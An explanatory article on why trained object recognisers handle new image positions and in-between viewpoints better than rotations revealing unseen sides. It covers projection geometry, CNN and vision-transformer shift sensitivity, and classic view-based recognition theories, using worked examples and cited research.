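# Interpolation and extrapolation in object recognition: why trained vision systems cope with new positions but not with unseen sides

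## How a new position and a new side change the image

Object recognition is the task of identifying which object, or which kind of object, an image shows. Most systems that do this today are trained recognisers. Their designers supply many labelled images rather than a description of what, say, a mug looks like, and a learning procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. The important test is how well the system then identifies objects in images that were not among the examples.

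Some of those new images are much harder than others. A recogniser that has learned a mug from the front usually still recognises it when it moves towards the corner of the picture or turns to an angle between two training angles, but often fails when the back of the mug faces the camera. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have studied this difference since the late 1980s as one between interpolation (answering correctly for a case between the training cases) and extrapolation (answering for a case outside their range). The contrast is not absolute, because networks partly learn their tolerance of position and recognise some unseen orientations well. Still, a good part of the difference comes from the way solid objects form flat images, before any learning starts, and can be understood with school trigonometry.

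### The six numbers of a pose

A view is a two-dimensional image of an object from one direction. Lighting and background affect a view, but the main influence here is pose, the object's position and orientation relative to the camera. *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel, 2023) describes pose in the usual way, with six numbers. Three give the object's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the camera. The other three give its rotation. Pitch is rotation about a horizontal axis running across the picture (like nodding the head), yaw is rotation about the vertical axis (like shaking it), and roll is rotation about the camera's line of sight (like tilting it towards the shoulder).

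Roll, also called in-plane rotation, turns the image like a photograph rotated on a table, and no new surface appears. Pitch and yaw are rotations in depth, which change the shape of the image and can bring new surfaces into view.

For an object some distance from the camera, four of the six numbers have simple effects. Two of them shift the image, one enlarges or shrinks it, and roll rotates it. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that developers commonly get approximate tolerance to these four by augmentation, which means making extra training images by cropping, rescaling and rotating existing ones. One can picture the remaining two, pitch and yaw, as a point on a viewing sphere, an imaginary globe centred on the object, where each point is a direction from which a camera could look in.

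Rotating an object in depth changes its image in two ways. The first is self-occlusion, in which one part of the object hides another, so some parts disappear and others appear as it turns. The second is a change in projection, which shifts even fully visible points relative to one another. To study the effect of projection on its own, researchers often use paperclip objects, which are bent three-dimensional wires with almost no self-occlusion from any direction. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, show such wires next to amoeba-like blobs, on which a 75-degree turn hides and reveals a great deal.

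### Sliding and turning two points

The simplest model of a camera is orthographic projection, written in course slides from the University of Washington as (x, y, z) → (x, y). Each point keeps its horizontal and vertical coordinates and loses its depth. The model is a good approximation when objects are far away compared with their own size, as with a telephoto lens. Here x runs across the picture, y upwards, and z towards the camera, with the origin on a vertical axis through the object.

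Suppose two points on a wire object have the same height and the same horizontal position, x = 1, but one lies at depth z = 0 and the other at z = 2, two units nearer the camera. They fall on the same spot in the image. If the object moves 3 units to the right, the x coordinate of every point in the image increases by 3, so both points land at x = 4 and still coincide. Shifting the first image 3 units to the right would therefore produce the second. The other image-plane changes work the same way. Enlargement by a factor s sends (x, y) to (sx, sy), and roll by an angle r gives x' = x cos r − y sin r and y' = x sin r + y cos r. All of these rules use only x and y, which the image contains.

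Turning the object about the vertical axis by an angle t is different. (It is also the case with which Ullman and Basri (1991), in *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, introduce their own method of recognition.) The height y stays as it was, and the horizontal coordinate becomes

x' = x cos t + z sin t.

At t = 30 degrees, the cosine is about 0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The point at depth 0 moves to 0.87 and the point at depth 2 moves to 1.87, so the one spot in the first image becomes two. If both points had been at depth 0, the first image would have looked the same, but the second would have shown a single spot. Applying the rule therefore requires each point's depth, z, which cannot be read from a single image.

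The same formula shows that how much the image changes with each degree of rotation depends on the object and the starting view. For a very small turn from the starting position, each point shifts in proportion to its depth. The image of a long object seen end-on changes quickly because the depths are large, whereas the image of a flat object seen broadside hardly changes at first. Stewart, Fleming and Schütz (2024), in *A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special*, computed how far, on average, the surface points of rendered objects move in the image with each 5-degree turn. They also showed people pairs of views up to 15 degrees apart and asked whether the two were the same. For 32 of 34 objects, people noticed a small turn more readily from the front or back than from an oblique view, and the computed shifts predicted the size of that advantage for different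 objects. Many recognition experiments space their views by equal angles, but the resulting images do not necessarily differ by equal amounts.

Orthographic projection treats a sideways slide as a pure shift of the image, which is accurate only when the object is far enough from the camera. In a pinhole camera, a point at sideways position X and distance Z from the camera appears at x' = f X/Z, where f is the focal length; *Pinhole image formation and linear perspective* gives the geometry. A slide of 3 units therefore moves a point's image by 3f/Z, which is more for near points than for far ones. If the camera is 10 units from the object's axis, the images of the two points in the example move by 0.30f and 0.375f, a difference of 25 per cent. At 100 units the difference is about 2 per cent. The slide also changes the angle from which the camera sees the object, by about 17 degrees at 10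 units and under 2 degrees at 100, so a close object that moves sideways shows slightly more of one side.

Whether the rule includes z also determines what a recogniser can carry over from one object to another. Sliding follows the same rule for every object, but the effect of a turn depends on depths that differ from object to object. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* with a very simple model that described each new image by its similarity to stored images of other objects at many positions or angles. Using stored patches of random noise, the model could recognise faces shifted by up to 40 pixels either way in images 256 pixels wide, and its performance stayed level as the shifts grew. For rotation in depth, stored images helped only when they came from the same class as the test objects, so faces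 helped with faces and bumpy cones with bumpy cones. The model had a single layer and worked on raw pixels, so the result is better evidence about the geometry than about what a large network might be able to do.

### Three kinds of new view

New views of a familiar object fall into three kinds, according to what the training images leave open.

The easiest changes are those within the image plane (a shift, a change of size or a roll), because one training image determines the new view, apart from the small perspective effects just described.

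The next kind of change is a rotation in depth that shows the same surfaces, such as a paperclip object at any angle, or the front of a mug from a few degrees further round. Everything in the new view was also visible in training. A single image lacks depth information, but several images from different directions together provide it. For a rigid wire object, Basri and Ullman calculate that three views suffice to predict all the others. The training images can therefore determine the right answer, even if a particular recogniser doesn't extract it.

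A rotation is hard to handle when it brings an unseen side into view, meaning a part of the object's surface that appears in none of its training images. Suppose a recogniser has to name each of two mugs of the same make, one of which has a logo on its back, but every training image shows a front. The two sets of training images could be identical, so no learning procedure can work out from them which mug has the logo, and more pictures of the fronts would not help.

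An unseen side usually comes into view gradually. If the mug is a plain cylinder under orthographic projection, each image shows half its circumference, so training images at every yaw angle from −30 to 30 degrees together show 240 degrees of it and leave 120 degrees unseen at the back. When the mug turns to 60 degrees, the unseen strip fills only about 7 per cent of its width in the image, because the strip is at the side and almost edge-on. At 90 degrees it fills a quarter of the width, and at 180 degrees about 87 per cent. So if a recogniser of simple convex objects collapses just past the last training angle, missing surface is a poor explanation, because the recogniser has already seen most of the surface in view and is failing to cope with the change of shape.

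How much the missing surface matters depends on the recognition task. Instance recognition means telling one individual object from similar ones, while category recognition means naming the kind of thing it is. A recogniser needs the logo to tell which mug it is seeing, but the rim and handle are enough to identify it as a mug from almost any side. Bülthoff and colleagues stress that individuals within a category tend to share the same parts in much the same arrangement, so telling them apart depends on fine differences of shape, which rotation in depth disturbs. An experiment that tests category recognition can therefore report far better tolerance of new views than one that tests instance recognition, even with the same images.

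### What can stand in for a missing side

If the training images of an object do not determine what its back looks like, a vision system has to infer it from a regularity such as symmetry or from knowledge of other objects. Moses and Ullman (1992) showed the importance of such information in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*. They considered a function that takes any image of any object made of points, stores no information about particular objects, and gives the same output for every view of the same object. They proved that such a function must give the same output for all images, so it cannot tell objects apart.

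Any two images, A and B, with the same number of dots can be linked by a third image, C, which takes its horizontal coordinates from A and its vertical coordinates from B. Some object looks like A from the front and like C from above, and another looks like C from the front and like B from the side. The function must treat A and C alike because they show the same object, and it must treat C and B alike for the same reason, so it must also treat A and B alike. This result holds even if the function is allowed to misidentify each object from a substantial fraction of viewing directions. Some discrimination becomes possible if the objects are restricted to a limited class, and the properties of that class set an upper bound on how much.

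Bilateral symmetry is one such restriction. Poggio and Vetter (1992), in *Recognition and Structure from One 2D Model View*, proved that a single view is enough to recognize any object with this symmetry, provided the view is not an accidental one. Take a symmetric pair of points at (x, z) and (−x, z), where z is depth. After the object turns by an angle t, the points appear in the image at x cos t + z sin t and −x cos t + z sin t. Half their sum is z sin t and half their difference is x cos t, so one image gives the depth of every pair, up to a scale factor that depends on the angle. In an exactly frontal view t is zero, so the sum is zero for every pair and the image gives no information about depth. This is why a frontal view counts as accidental. The method also requires knowing which points form pairs.

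If a solid object is symmetric, a view of one side can be used to work out what an unseen side looks like. For example, the mirror image of a car's left side is a fair picture of its right side. Vetter, Poggio and Bülthoff (1992), in *3D Object Recognition*, call such pictures virtual views and report experiments on people that support predictions from the idea. A virtual view is wrong wherever the object isn't symmetric, as with a mug that has a logo on one side.

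Experience of other objects can also help predict an unseen side, though less precisely. Poggio and Vetter describe "linear object classes", in which the shape of each member is a weighted mixture of the shapes of a few example members. The weights that reproduce a new member's front view from the examples' front views also produce its side view from their side views. Real categories fit this scheme to varying degrees. Leibo and colleagues computed an index of how similarly the members of a category transform as they turn. Faces scored highest among the natural categories they tested, chairs scored very low, and wire objects scored lowest of all. Experience of other mugs makes it likely that the back of a new mug is curved and that it may carry a design, but it doesn't help predict the particular logo.

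### Between and beyond the training range

The training range is the set of poses in which an object appeared during training. Coverage is how much of the space of possible poses the training images sample, and how densely. Three images spread over yaw angles from −30 to 30 degrees have the same range as twenty-one spread over the same angles, but they sample it less densely.

The definitions are easy to apply when a rigid object turns about a fixed axis, since its views then form a one-dimensional space (Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar, 1997). If training used views at 0 and 30 degrees, a correct answer at 10 degrees is interpolation in viewing angle and a correct answer at 50 degrees is extrapolation. On a full circle, however, someone must choose which arc counts as "between", because two training views are joined by an arc in each direction. Bülthoff and colleagues describe an experiment with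 two training views 75 degrees apart on the equator of the viewing sphere. Test views on the 75-degree arc between them counted as "inter", views on the remaining 285 degrees as "extra", and views on a meridian through one of the training views as "ortho". An ortho view can be close to a training view in degrees but still depend on a rotation that the training images never included.

The terms interpolation and extrapolation are therefore clear only when the space is stated. If a system is trained on a mug at yaw angles from −30 to 30 degrees and tested at a yaw of 10 and a pitch of 20, the test view is inside the training range for yaw but outside it for pitch. A mug that was always in the centre of its training images and now appears in a corner requires extrapolation in position, though the change is geometrically simple. If views are compared by raw pixel values instead of angles, even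 a view between two training angles may count as outside the training data, though researchers disputed this in 2021.

A view outside the training range does not always show an unseen side. A paperclip object turned by 180 degrees is as far as possible in angle from its only training view, yet it shows no new surface. Under orthographic projection, the depth term drops out because sin 180° is zero, so the new image is the mirror image of the old one. Conversely, a new surface can appear within the training range. If an object has a deep, narrow slot and the training images show it from the left and from the right, a view from straight ahead lies between them in angle but shows the floor of the slot for the first time.

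## Recognising objects in new positions, from 1980

A shift within the picture follows the same rule for every object, so an engineer can build tolerance of it into a network before training starts. Kunihiko Fukushima did so in 1980 with the neocognitron, a many-layered network for recognising written characters. Each layer detected the same small features at every place in the image, and later layers combined the features detected by earlier ones. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, quote Fukushima's claim that the final response "is not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all". Fukushima also showed experimentally that the output stayed the same when characters moved, changed size or bent slightly, even when those characters were absent from training.

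In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type to read handwritten zip codes, using backpropagation, which adjusts every number in a network to reduce its errors. These networks became known as convolutional neural networks, and from 2012 they dominated object recognition for most of a decade.

### One filter at every position

To convolve a row of pixels with a filter is to slide a short list of numbers along the row and, at each position, multiply the pixels beneath by those numbers and add up the products. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, write this for a row x and a filter f as

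y[t] = Σ f[j] x[t − j],

where j runs over the positions in the filter. Take the three-number filter (−1, 2, −1), which responds strongly to a thin bright line, and count any pixel beyond the ends of the row as zero.

| Picture | Row of pixels | Responses of the filter | Largest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin line | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 −1 2 −1 0 0 0 0 | 2 |
| Same line, three places to the right | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 −1 2 −1 0 | 2 |
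| Wide bar | 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | −1 1 0 1 −1 0 0 0 | 1 |

When the line moves three places, the pattern of responses also moves three places. This is equivariance, meaning that the internal response changes in step with the input. The responses still differ between the two pictures, so they aren't yet invariant. Pooling makes them invariant by replacing the responses at many positions with a single number, such as their maximum or average. Here the maximum is 2 for the line, at any position away from the ends of the row, and 1 for the bar, so the network can tell a line from a bar regardless of position.

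A real network applies many two-dimensional filters in each layer, and later layers filter the responses of earlier ones. Because the network uses the same filters at every position, it has far fewer numbers to learn, and it can detect a feature anywhere in the image after learning it in one place.

### Why there is no such filter for turning

Sharing filters works because a shift rearranges pixels in the same way whatever the picture shows, for example by moving the contents of column 3 to column 6. Rotation within the image and enlargement are also fixed rearrangements, apart from some rounding to the pixel grid. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) lists several networks with built-in tolerance of such rotation or of changes in size.

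When objects turn in depth, no fixed rearrangement of pixels can convert one view of every object into the next. Two objects can look identical before a turn and different after it, like the two points described earlier, so such a rule would have to give two different results from the same input. A network can still pool over several views of an object, but it has to learn from examples which views belong together.

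### What gets lost when a network skips positions

Even for shifts, most convolutional networks differ from the scheme above. To save computation, they keep only some of the responses, for instance every second one, which is called subsampling or stride. If the network in the example keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, then with the line at position 3 the remaining responses are 0, 2, 0, 0 and the maximum is still 2. With the line at position 4, they are 0, −1, −1, 0 and the maximum falls to 0. With the line at position 5, the maximum is 2 again, so the network tolerates shifts of two places but not of one.

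Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's answer. They chose 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested six pretrained networks on pairs of images made from them. In one test, they cropped a square from each photograph, then moved the crop one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, put it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. People can't see the difference. For three of the networks, the top answer changed in 6 to 7 per cent of the cropped pairs and 18 to 20 per cent of the shrunken ones, and the highest rate in any test was close to 30 per cent. The researchers applied the same small shift to every image, without searching for one that would fool each network.

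Subsampling was part of the cause. One of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, keeps only one position in 60 along each direction by its last layer, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only 1 in 3,600 possible shifts. When they trained classifiers on the output of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5 per cent of answers, and the rate rose with depth. They also proved that a network that pools over the whole image without subsampling is fully invariant, and trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. It was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, at roughly 80 per cent, and shifts never changed its answers. On larger images, this kind of network needs too much computation.

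Zhang's remedy is to blur the responses before discarding any. In his example, a network takes the larger number in each successive pair of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. The result is 0 1 0 1, but it becomes 1 1 1 1 if the row is shifted by one place. With blurring, the two results are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much closer. In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, blurring raised the share of ImageNet photographs classified the same way after two different random shifts from 89.2 to 91.3 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent, although blurring discards information.

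Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found the benefit fairly small. A one-pixel shift still changed about 15 per cent of answers when the photographs were shrunk and placed on a black background. They argue that the blur helps so little because networks apply nonlinear steps after it. In their example, a single bright point, blurred and subsampled, gives 0 4 4 0 in one position and 1 6 1 0 in the next. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

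*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) went further, with a scheme that uses the responses themselves to choose which positions to keep. In the three-number example, the network would keep the even positions when the line is at 4 and the odd ones when it is at 3, so the maximum would be 2 both times. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends the blurring approach to the nonlinear steps.

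### Photographs with the object in the middle

Augmentation with random crops might seem enough to repair these faults, since it shows a network the same dog in many slightly different positions. Azulay and Weiss think it teaches tolerance only for images that resemble the training images, and those are a narrow selection. When they marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, almost all the pictures turned out to be centred close-ups of the face. They call this photographer's bias. (Photographers favour certain viewing angles too, which matters for tests of unusual poses.)

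To check the explanation, they scored each test image by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but it changed the answer nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical, even though the crops came from the same procedure the developers had used in training. Extra training with shrunken photographs on black backgrounds helped mainly with other pictures of that kind. The networks' learned tolerance of shifts is therefore closer to interpolation among familiar pictures than to a general rule.

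### How the edge of the picture gives position away

Kayhan and van Gemert found another way for a network to pick up an object's position. A filter near the border extends past the image, and networks usually fill the missing pixels with zeros and record responses only at positions inside the image. A filter might, for example, mark the position one place to the left of each bright pixel. If the only bright pixel is the first in its row, the mark falls outside the image and is lost. The filter's maximum response is therefore 0 when the pixel is at the left edge and 1 when it is anywhere else, so the network can distinguish the two cases. With one layer and a single filter 5 pixels square, their network learned to tell perfectly whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image, a task on which a position-invariant network would do no better than chance.

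The effect reaches far from the border in deep networks because each layer passes it further inwards. The researchers placed small photographs in opposite corners of a black square, then surrounded the square with wider and wider black margins. The 18-layer network ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a margin of 128 pixels. In a standard ImageNet input, which is 224 pixels across, no point is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

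They also showed that a network will use position even when it doesn't need to. The task was to say whether a red block lay to the left or right of a green one. During training, every pair with red on the left appeared near the top of the image and every pair with green on the left near the bottom. A network with ordinary zero padding scored 99.8 per cent on new images arranged in the same way, but 8.4 per cent when the heights were swapped, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because it had mostly learned to use height. With enough padding for every number in the filter to be applied to every pixel, the network scored 89.7 per cent in both arrangements. The same change raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 per cent when it had only 50 training photographs per ImageNet category, but made little difference when data was plentiful. Kayhan and van Gemert acknowledge that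 position isn't always a false clue, since the sky is usually at the top of an image.

### Training in one place and testing in another

One-pixel shifts test a network's stability. A harder test, extrapolation in position, is to train the network on an object in one place and test it on the same object somewhere quite different. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be*, placed images 50 pixels across at the left of a black canvas 224 pixels across, trained networks to identify them there, and then tested the networks on the same images all over the canvas.

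A VGG16 network (a 16-layer design from 2014) started from random numbers and was trained on handwritten letters shown in only one place. It scored about 5 per cent across the canvas, where guessing among the 26 classes would give 3.8. The same design scored 84 per cent when it was trained on ImageNet before the letters, which were again shown in only one place. ImageNet training improved all seven designs tested, and only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the image sets without it.

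The convolutional layers of VGG16 feed into final layers with separate weights for each position, so when an object moves, the responses to it pass through weights that were not trained for them. When Biscione and Bowers replaced this arrangement with average pooling over all positions, VGG16 reached 98 per cent without pretraining. But ResNet-50, which already has such pooling, still did poorly without pretraining. Its accuracy across the canvas formed a checkerboard pattern, which other researchers attribute to subsampling.

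To recognise objects in new positions, a network had to be pretrained on the same objects moving across the whole canvas. Seeing something at every position wasn't enough. Biscione and Bowers tested this by dividing the canvas into nine areas and training VGG16 with two letters confined to each. The network then recognised letters only in their own areas, and it didn't generalise to new positions for digits that it learned afterwards. When the training objects did move across the whole canvas, simple images were enough, and the resulting tolerance extended to kinds of image that the network had never seen.

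Later training could also reduce the tolerance to new positions. Networks learned to identify rendered 3D objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy dropped to about 80 per cent after further training with the same objects in one place. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) had already likewise concluded, from tests on digits, that shifted training images matter more to this tolerance than architecture does.

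Objects are easier to recognise at positions between the training positions. Rolls and Webb (2014), in *Finding and recognizing objects in natural scenes*, trained VisNet, a model of the brain's visual areas, on four objects at 25 points of a grid, and it also recognised them reasonably well between those points. They wrote that cells in the primate temporal cortex tolerate shifts of only about 9 degrees of visual angle in cluttered scenes, and that eye movements compensate for larger shifts.

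### Vision transformers

Since 2020, many of the strongest recognisers have been vision transformers, which in their basic form have no sliding filters. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) explain in *Alias-Free ViT* how this affects the network's response to shifted images. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, turns each into a list of numbers by the same learned rule, and adds a code for the patch's position. Attention layers then combine each patch's numbers with information from all the others.

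Parts of this design treat all positions alike. The network applies the same rule to every patch, and without the position codes, attention would treat the patches as an unordered set. But the codes label each patch with its place, and a shift of less than a patch width changes the contents of every patch. The design therefore makes the network only partly tolerant of shifts, and the network has to learn the rest from training images that show objects in many places.

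Trained vision systems cope imperfectly with new positions. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested large models including OpenCLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. A realistic one-pixel shift, in which new scenery enters at the edge, significantly changed the model's internal description of about 40 per cent of test images. Networks designed to be completely unaffected by cyclic shifts, in which pixels leaving one side re-enter at the other, still failed on 11 per cent of realistic shifts. These figures are not error rates, because a model can still give the right answer when its internal description changes.

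Michaeli and Soudry measured how shifting an image affects a model's answers, starting with XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolution. The small version classified 82.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 70.9 per cent correctly at every cyclic shift of up to six pixels in each direction. After they removed the sources of shift sensitivity, the figures were 81.8 and 81.3 per cent. In a comparison using realistic crops, a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the designs tested, though it was less sensitive than several of them to shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

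The amount of position information varies a good deal between models. *What DINO saw* (2026) measures how well a linear formula can recover a patch's position from a model's internal features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, DINOv3 models scored 0.90 or higher and a small DINOv2 scored between 0.70 and 0.89, while CLIP, the original caption-matching model, scored no more than 0.12. *INSID3* (2026) also finds a strong effect in DINOv3. When the model compares a point in one picture with all the patches of another, it rates patches at the same location as similar regardless of what they show. DINOv2 is much less affected by that measure. The two studies differ on how serious DINOv2's bias is because they test different things, and a formula can recover position from features even when position has little effect on how the model compares patches.

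A low score for position information does not guarantee that a model treats all positions equally. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) tests CLIP and related models for a bias towards the centre by placing the same object, at the same size and on the same background, in the central or an outer cell of a grid. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports that one vision transformer had a markedly stronger bias on ImageNet after caption-matching training than after training on images alone. The architecture was the same, so the difference must come from training. Smaller patches or higher resolution reduced the bias.

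### How much is architecture and how much is training

Zhang's experiments with a VGG network on CIFAR-10 compare how blurring and shifted training images affect tolerance of small shifts. With neither, the network gave two shifted copies of a picture the same answer 88.1 per cent of the time. Shifted training images alone raised this to 96.6 per cent, a wide blur alone to 98.1, and both together to 98.8. For large shifts, VGG16 gained most of its tolerance either from ImageNet training or from pooling over all positions. Architecture can provide nearly all the tolerance, but it can greatly lengthen training. Michaeli and Soudry's small model took 487 hours to train, against 69 for the ordinary version. In commonly used networks, convolution or a shared rule for patches makes the tolerance easier to learn, and training supplies much of the rest.

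A network can learn to recognise objects in new positions because the same rule applies to every object. VGG16 could apply what it had learned from photographs shown in different positions to letters it had seen in only one, because shifting changes the image of a letter in the same way as the image of a dog. Turning the objects changes their images in different ways.

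## Three theories of recognition from unseen views, 1986 to 1991

Predicting how an object will look after it rotates in depth requires the depth of each of its points, or equivalent information. Between 1986 and 1991, researchers developed three theories of how a vision system might make this prediction. In the first, the system stores a three-dimensional model of the object and rotates it to fit the image. In the second, it stores a few two-dimensional views and adds them together in the right proportions to produce new ones. In the third, view interpolation, it also stores two-dimensional views but only measures how closely a new image resembles them. Wallraven, Schwaninger and colleagues (2002) still divided view-based research along these lines.

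### Turning a stored model to fit the image

The best-known method that uses a three-dimensional model is alignment. Ullman (1986), in *An Approach to Object Recognition*, split the task into two stages. The system first uses a few matched features, or just the object's dominant orientation, to work out the pose in which each stored model would fit the image. It then compares every aligned model with the image and picks the closest. Because the first stage fixes the pose, the system has to search through the objects it knows but not through their possible views.

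Huttenlocher and Ullman showed in 1987 that three points matched between a stored model and an image are usually enough to calculate the pose of a rigid object far from the camera. At that range, distance affects only the size of the image, so the pose consists of three rotations, two shifts and a scale factor. Each matched point supplies two equations, one for its horizontal position and one for its vertical position, so three points give six equations for the six unknowns. A system could match both ends of a mug's handle and a chip on its rim, calculate the pose, draw the whole mug in that pose and check the drawing against the rest of the image.

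A complete three-dimensional model is not tied to any particular view, so the theory predicts equal accuracy from every direction, however far from the training views. Bülthoff and colleagues point out that if the system needs longer to compensate for a larger rotation, response times will still rise with the angle while error rates stay level.

Basri and Ullman note in *Linear Operator for Object Recognition* that alignment to such models needs a separate process to recover the object's three-dimensional structure. If that process works from images, the model can include only surfaces that appear in them. A model built from images of a mug's front would correctly predict how the front changes shape as the mug turns, but it would lack the back. The prediction of equal accuracy therefore applies to models that are complete from the start, such as an engineer's drawing, and to objects with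 no hidden surfaces.

### Describing an object by its parts

Irving Biederman's 1987 theory also relies on three-dimensional shape but does not need exact measurements. He proposed that people represent an object as an arrangement of simple volumes, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, which he called geons. A mug, for example, is a cylinder with a curved tube attached to its side. From almost any direction, a brick's outline has straight edges and a cylinder's has curved ones, so a system can produce the same description from many views without alignment.

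Bülthoff and colleagues explain that the theory needs several descriptions for one object, each valid over a limited range of views, because the description changes when a part appears or disappears. The system should recognize the mug equally well as long as the handle is visible, and less well when the handle is hidden behind the cup, unless it has also learned a description without a handle. The theory is mainly about everyday categories, such as mugs and chairs. It is little help in telling one paperclip object from another, because both consist of the same tubes and differ only in the angles between them.

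### Calculating a new view from two old ones

Ullman and Basri proposed a method that can produce a third view of a turning object from a weighted sum of two others. It never reconstructs depth, because the two views already contain the object's depths implicitly.

By the rule for turning about the vertical axis, a point with horizontal position x_0 and depth z in the first view appears, after a turn of p degrees, at

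x_p = x_0 cos p + z sin p.

Rearranging this gives the depth in terms of the two image positions:

z = (x_p − x_0 cos p) / sin p.

In a third view, t degrees from the first, the point appears at x_0 cos t + z sin t. Substituting for z and collecting terms gives

x_t = x_0 sin(p − t)/sin p + x_p sin t/sin p.

The formula no longer includes depth. The two multipliers depend only on the angles, so they are the same for every point on the object.

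If the stored views are 30 degrees apart, a view midway between them is 0.52 times the first plus 0.52 times the second. For a view at 90 degrees, the multipliers are −1.73 and 2. The two points in the earlier example, at depths 0 and 2, coincide at x = 1 in the first view and appear at 0.87 and 1.87 in the second. The formula puts them at 0 and 2 at 90 degrees. This is correct because a quarter turn converts each point's depth into its horizontal position.

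Ullman and Basri point out that the new view can lie outside the range of the stored ones. The method extrapolates exactly to any angle for a transparent wire object with matched points under orthographic projection.

A recogniser does not know t in advance, but it doesn't need to. It matches a few points between the new image and the stored views, then solves for the multipliers, a and b, that put those points in the right place. Two points are enough for rotation about a known axis. If the image shows the right object, the same multipliers will also put all the other points in place. For a rigid turn, they must satisfy a further condition,

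a² + b² + 2ab cos p = 1.

The multipliers −1.73 and 2 pass this test, since 3 + 4 − 6 = 1. Multipliers that fail it describe a stretched or squashed version of the object.

### How errors grow outside the stored views

Extrapolation is exact only if the measurements are exact. If the system locates each point to within one pixel in two stored views 30 degrees apart, its prediction midway between them can be wrong by about one pixel at most. At 90 degrees from the first view, the prediction can be wrong by 3.7 pixels, because the multipliers applied to the stored positions also enlarge their errors. Independent random errors partly cancel, but the typical error at 90 degrees is still 2.6 times the typical measurement error, compared with 0.7 times midway.

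How much the error grows depends on how far apart the stored views are. If they are 10 degrees apart, the multipliers for a view at 90 degrees are −5.67 and 5.76, and the typical error grows eightfold. If they are 90 degrees apart, the multipliers for a view at angle t are cos t and sin t, and the typical error does not grow for any t. Ullman and Basri suggest considering this stability when choosing which views to store. But widely spaced views of a solid object share less visible surface. Two views of a cylinder share five-sixths of their visible surface when they are 30 degrees apart and half when they are 90 degrees apart.

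### Turning about a different axis

One version of Ullman and Basri's method handles general rotations, including tilts forwards or backwards, by using three stored views, with one set of multipliers for horizontal coordinates and another for vertical ones. This version works only if the stored views differ enough both horizontally and vertically.

If all the stored views come from rotation about the vertical axis, each point has the same height in every one of them. Any weighted sum of those heights is just the original height times a constant. But when the object pitches by an angle q, the height of a point becomes

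y_q = y cos q − z sin q,

which depends on depth. Two points with the same height and different depths move apart in the image, and multiplying two equal heights by the same number cannot separate them. The method is therefore exact for further rotation about the vertical axis and fails for rotation about the horizontal one.

Ullman and Basri note that the method also fails when the three stored views are the starting view, one rotated only in pitch and one rotated only in yaw. Pitch doesn't change horizontal positions, so the three views supply only two different sets of them.

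The remedy is to mix the coordinates. The horizontal positions in two views 30 degrees apart in yaw already determine each point's depth, and nothing prevents the system from using that information to predict heights. For a pitch of 30 degrees, the mixed formula is

y_q = 0.87 y_0 + 0.87 x_0 − x_30,

where x_30 is the horizontal position in the second stored view. If the two points above are both at height 0, the formula gives new heights of 0 and −1. Putting their depths into the formula for pitch gives the same result. Two views, which Poggio and Basri independently realised could be enough, can therefore cover both axes, as long as they differ by more than a roll.

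Basri and Ullman prove a more general result. Under orthographic projection, each coordinate of a point in a new view is a weighted sum of the point's three original coordinates and a constant that accounts for shifts. The horizontal positions of 20 unrelated points can vary independently, but if the points belong to one rigid object, the list of their positions in any view is a weighted sum of the same four lists. Two views usually provide enough lists to reconstruct every other view.

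Two views are not enough to tell whether a new image shows the object itself or a stretched version of it. Checking this requires a third view. Ullman and Basri consider the check optional, because two different objects are very unlikely to be confused in this way if each has five or more points.

### From wires to cars

Ullman and Basri tried the method on photographs of two similar cars, a Volkswagen and a Saab. The model of each car consisted of three edge drawings, one from a starting view and one from 30 degrees to each side. To draw the Volkswagen at 15 degrees, the system added 0.56 of the first drawing and 0.46 of the second, and subtracted 0.02 of the third. Drawings made this way fitted photographs of the right car well throughout the 60-degree range, and the system could easily tell the two cars apart.

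The cars were therefore a test of interpolation. With a solid object, the method can use only edges that are visible in every picture, so Ullman and Basri kept only those that appeared in all three. For an object seen from both front and back, they propose several models, each covering a range of views that share the same visible points, so the front model can't predict what the back looks like.

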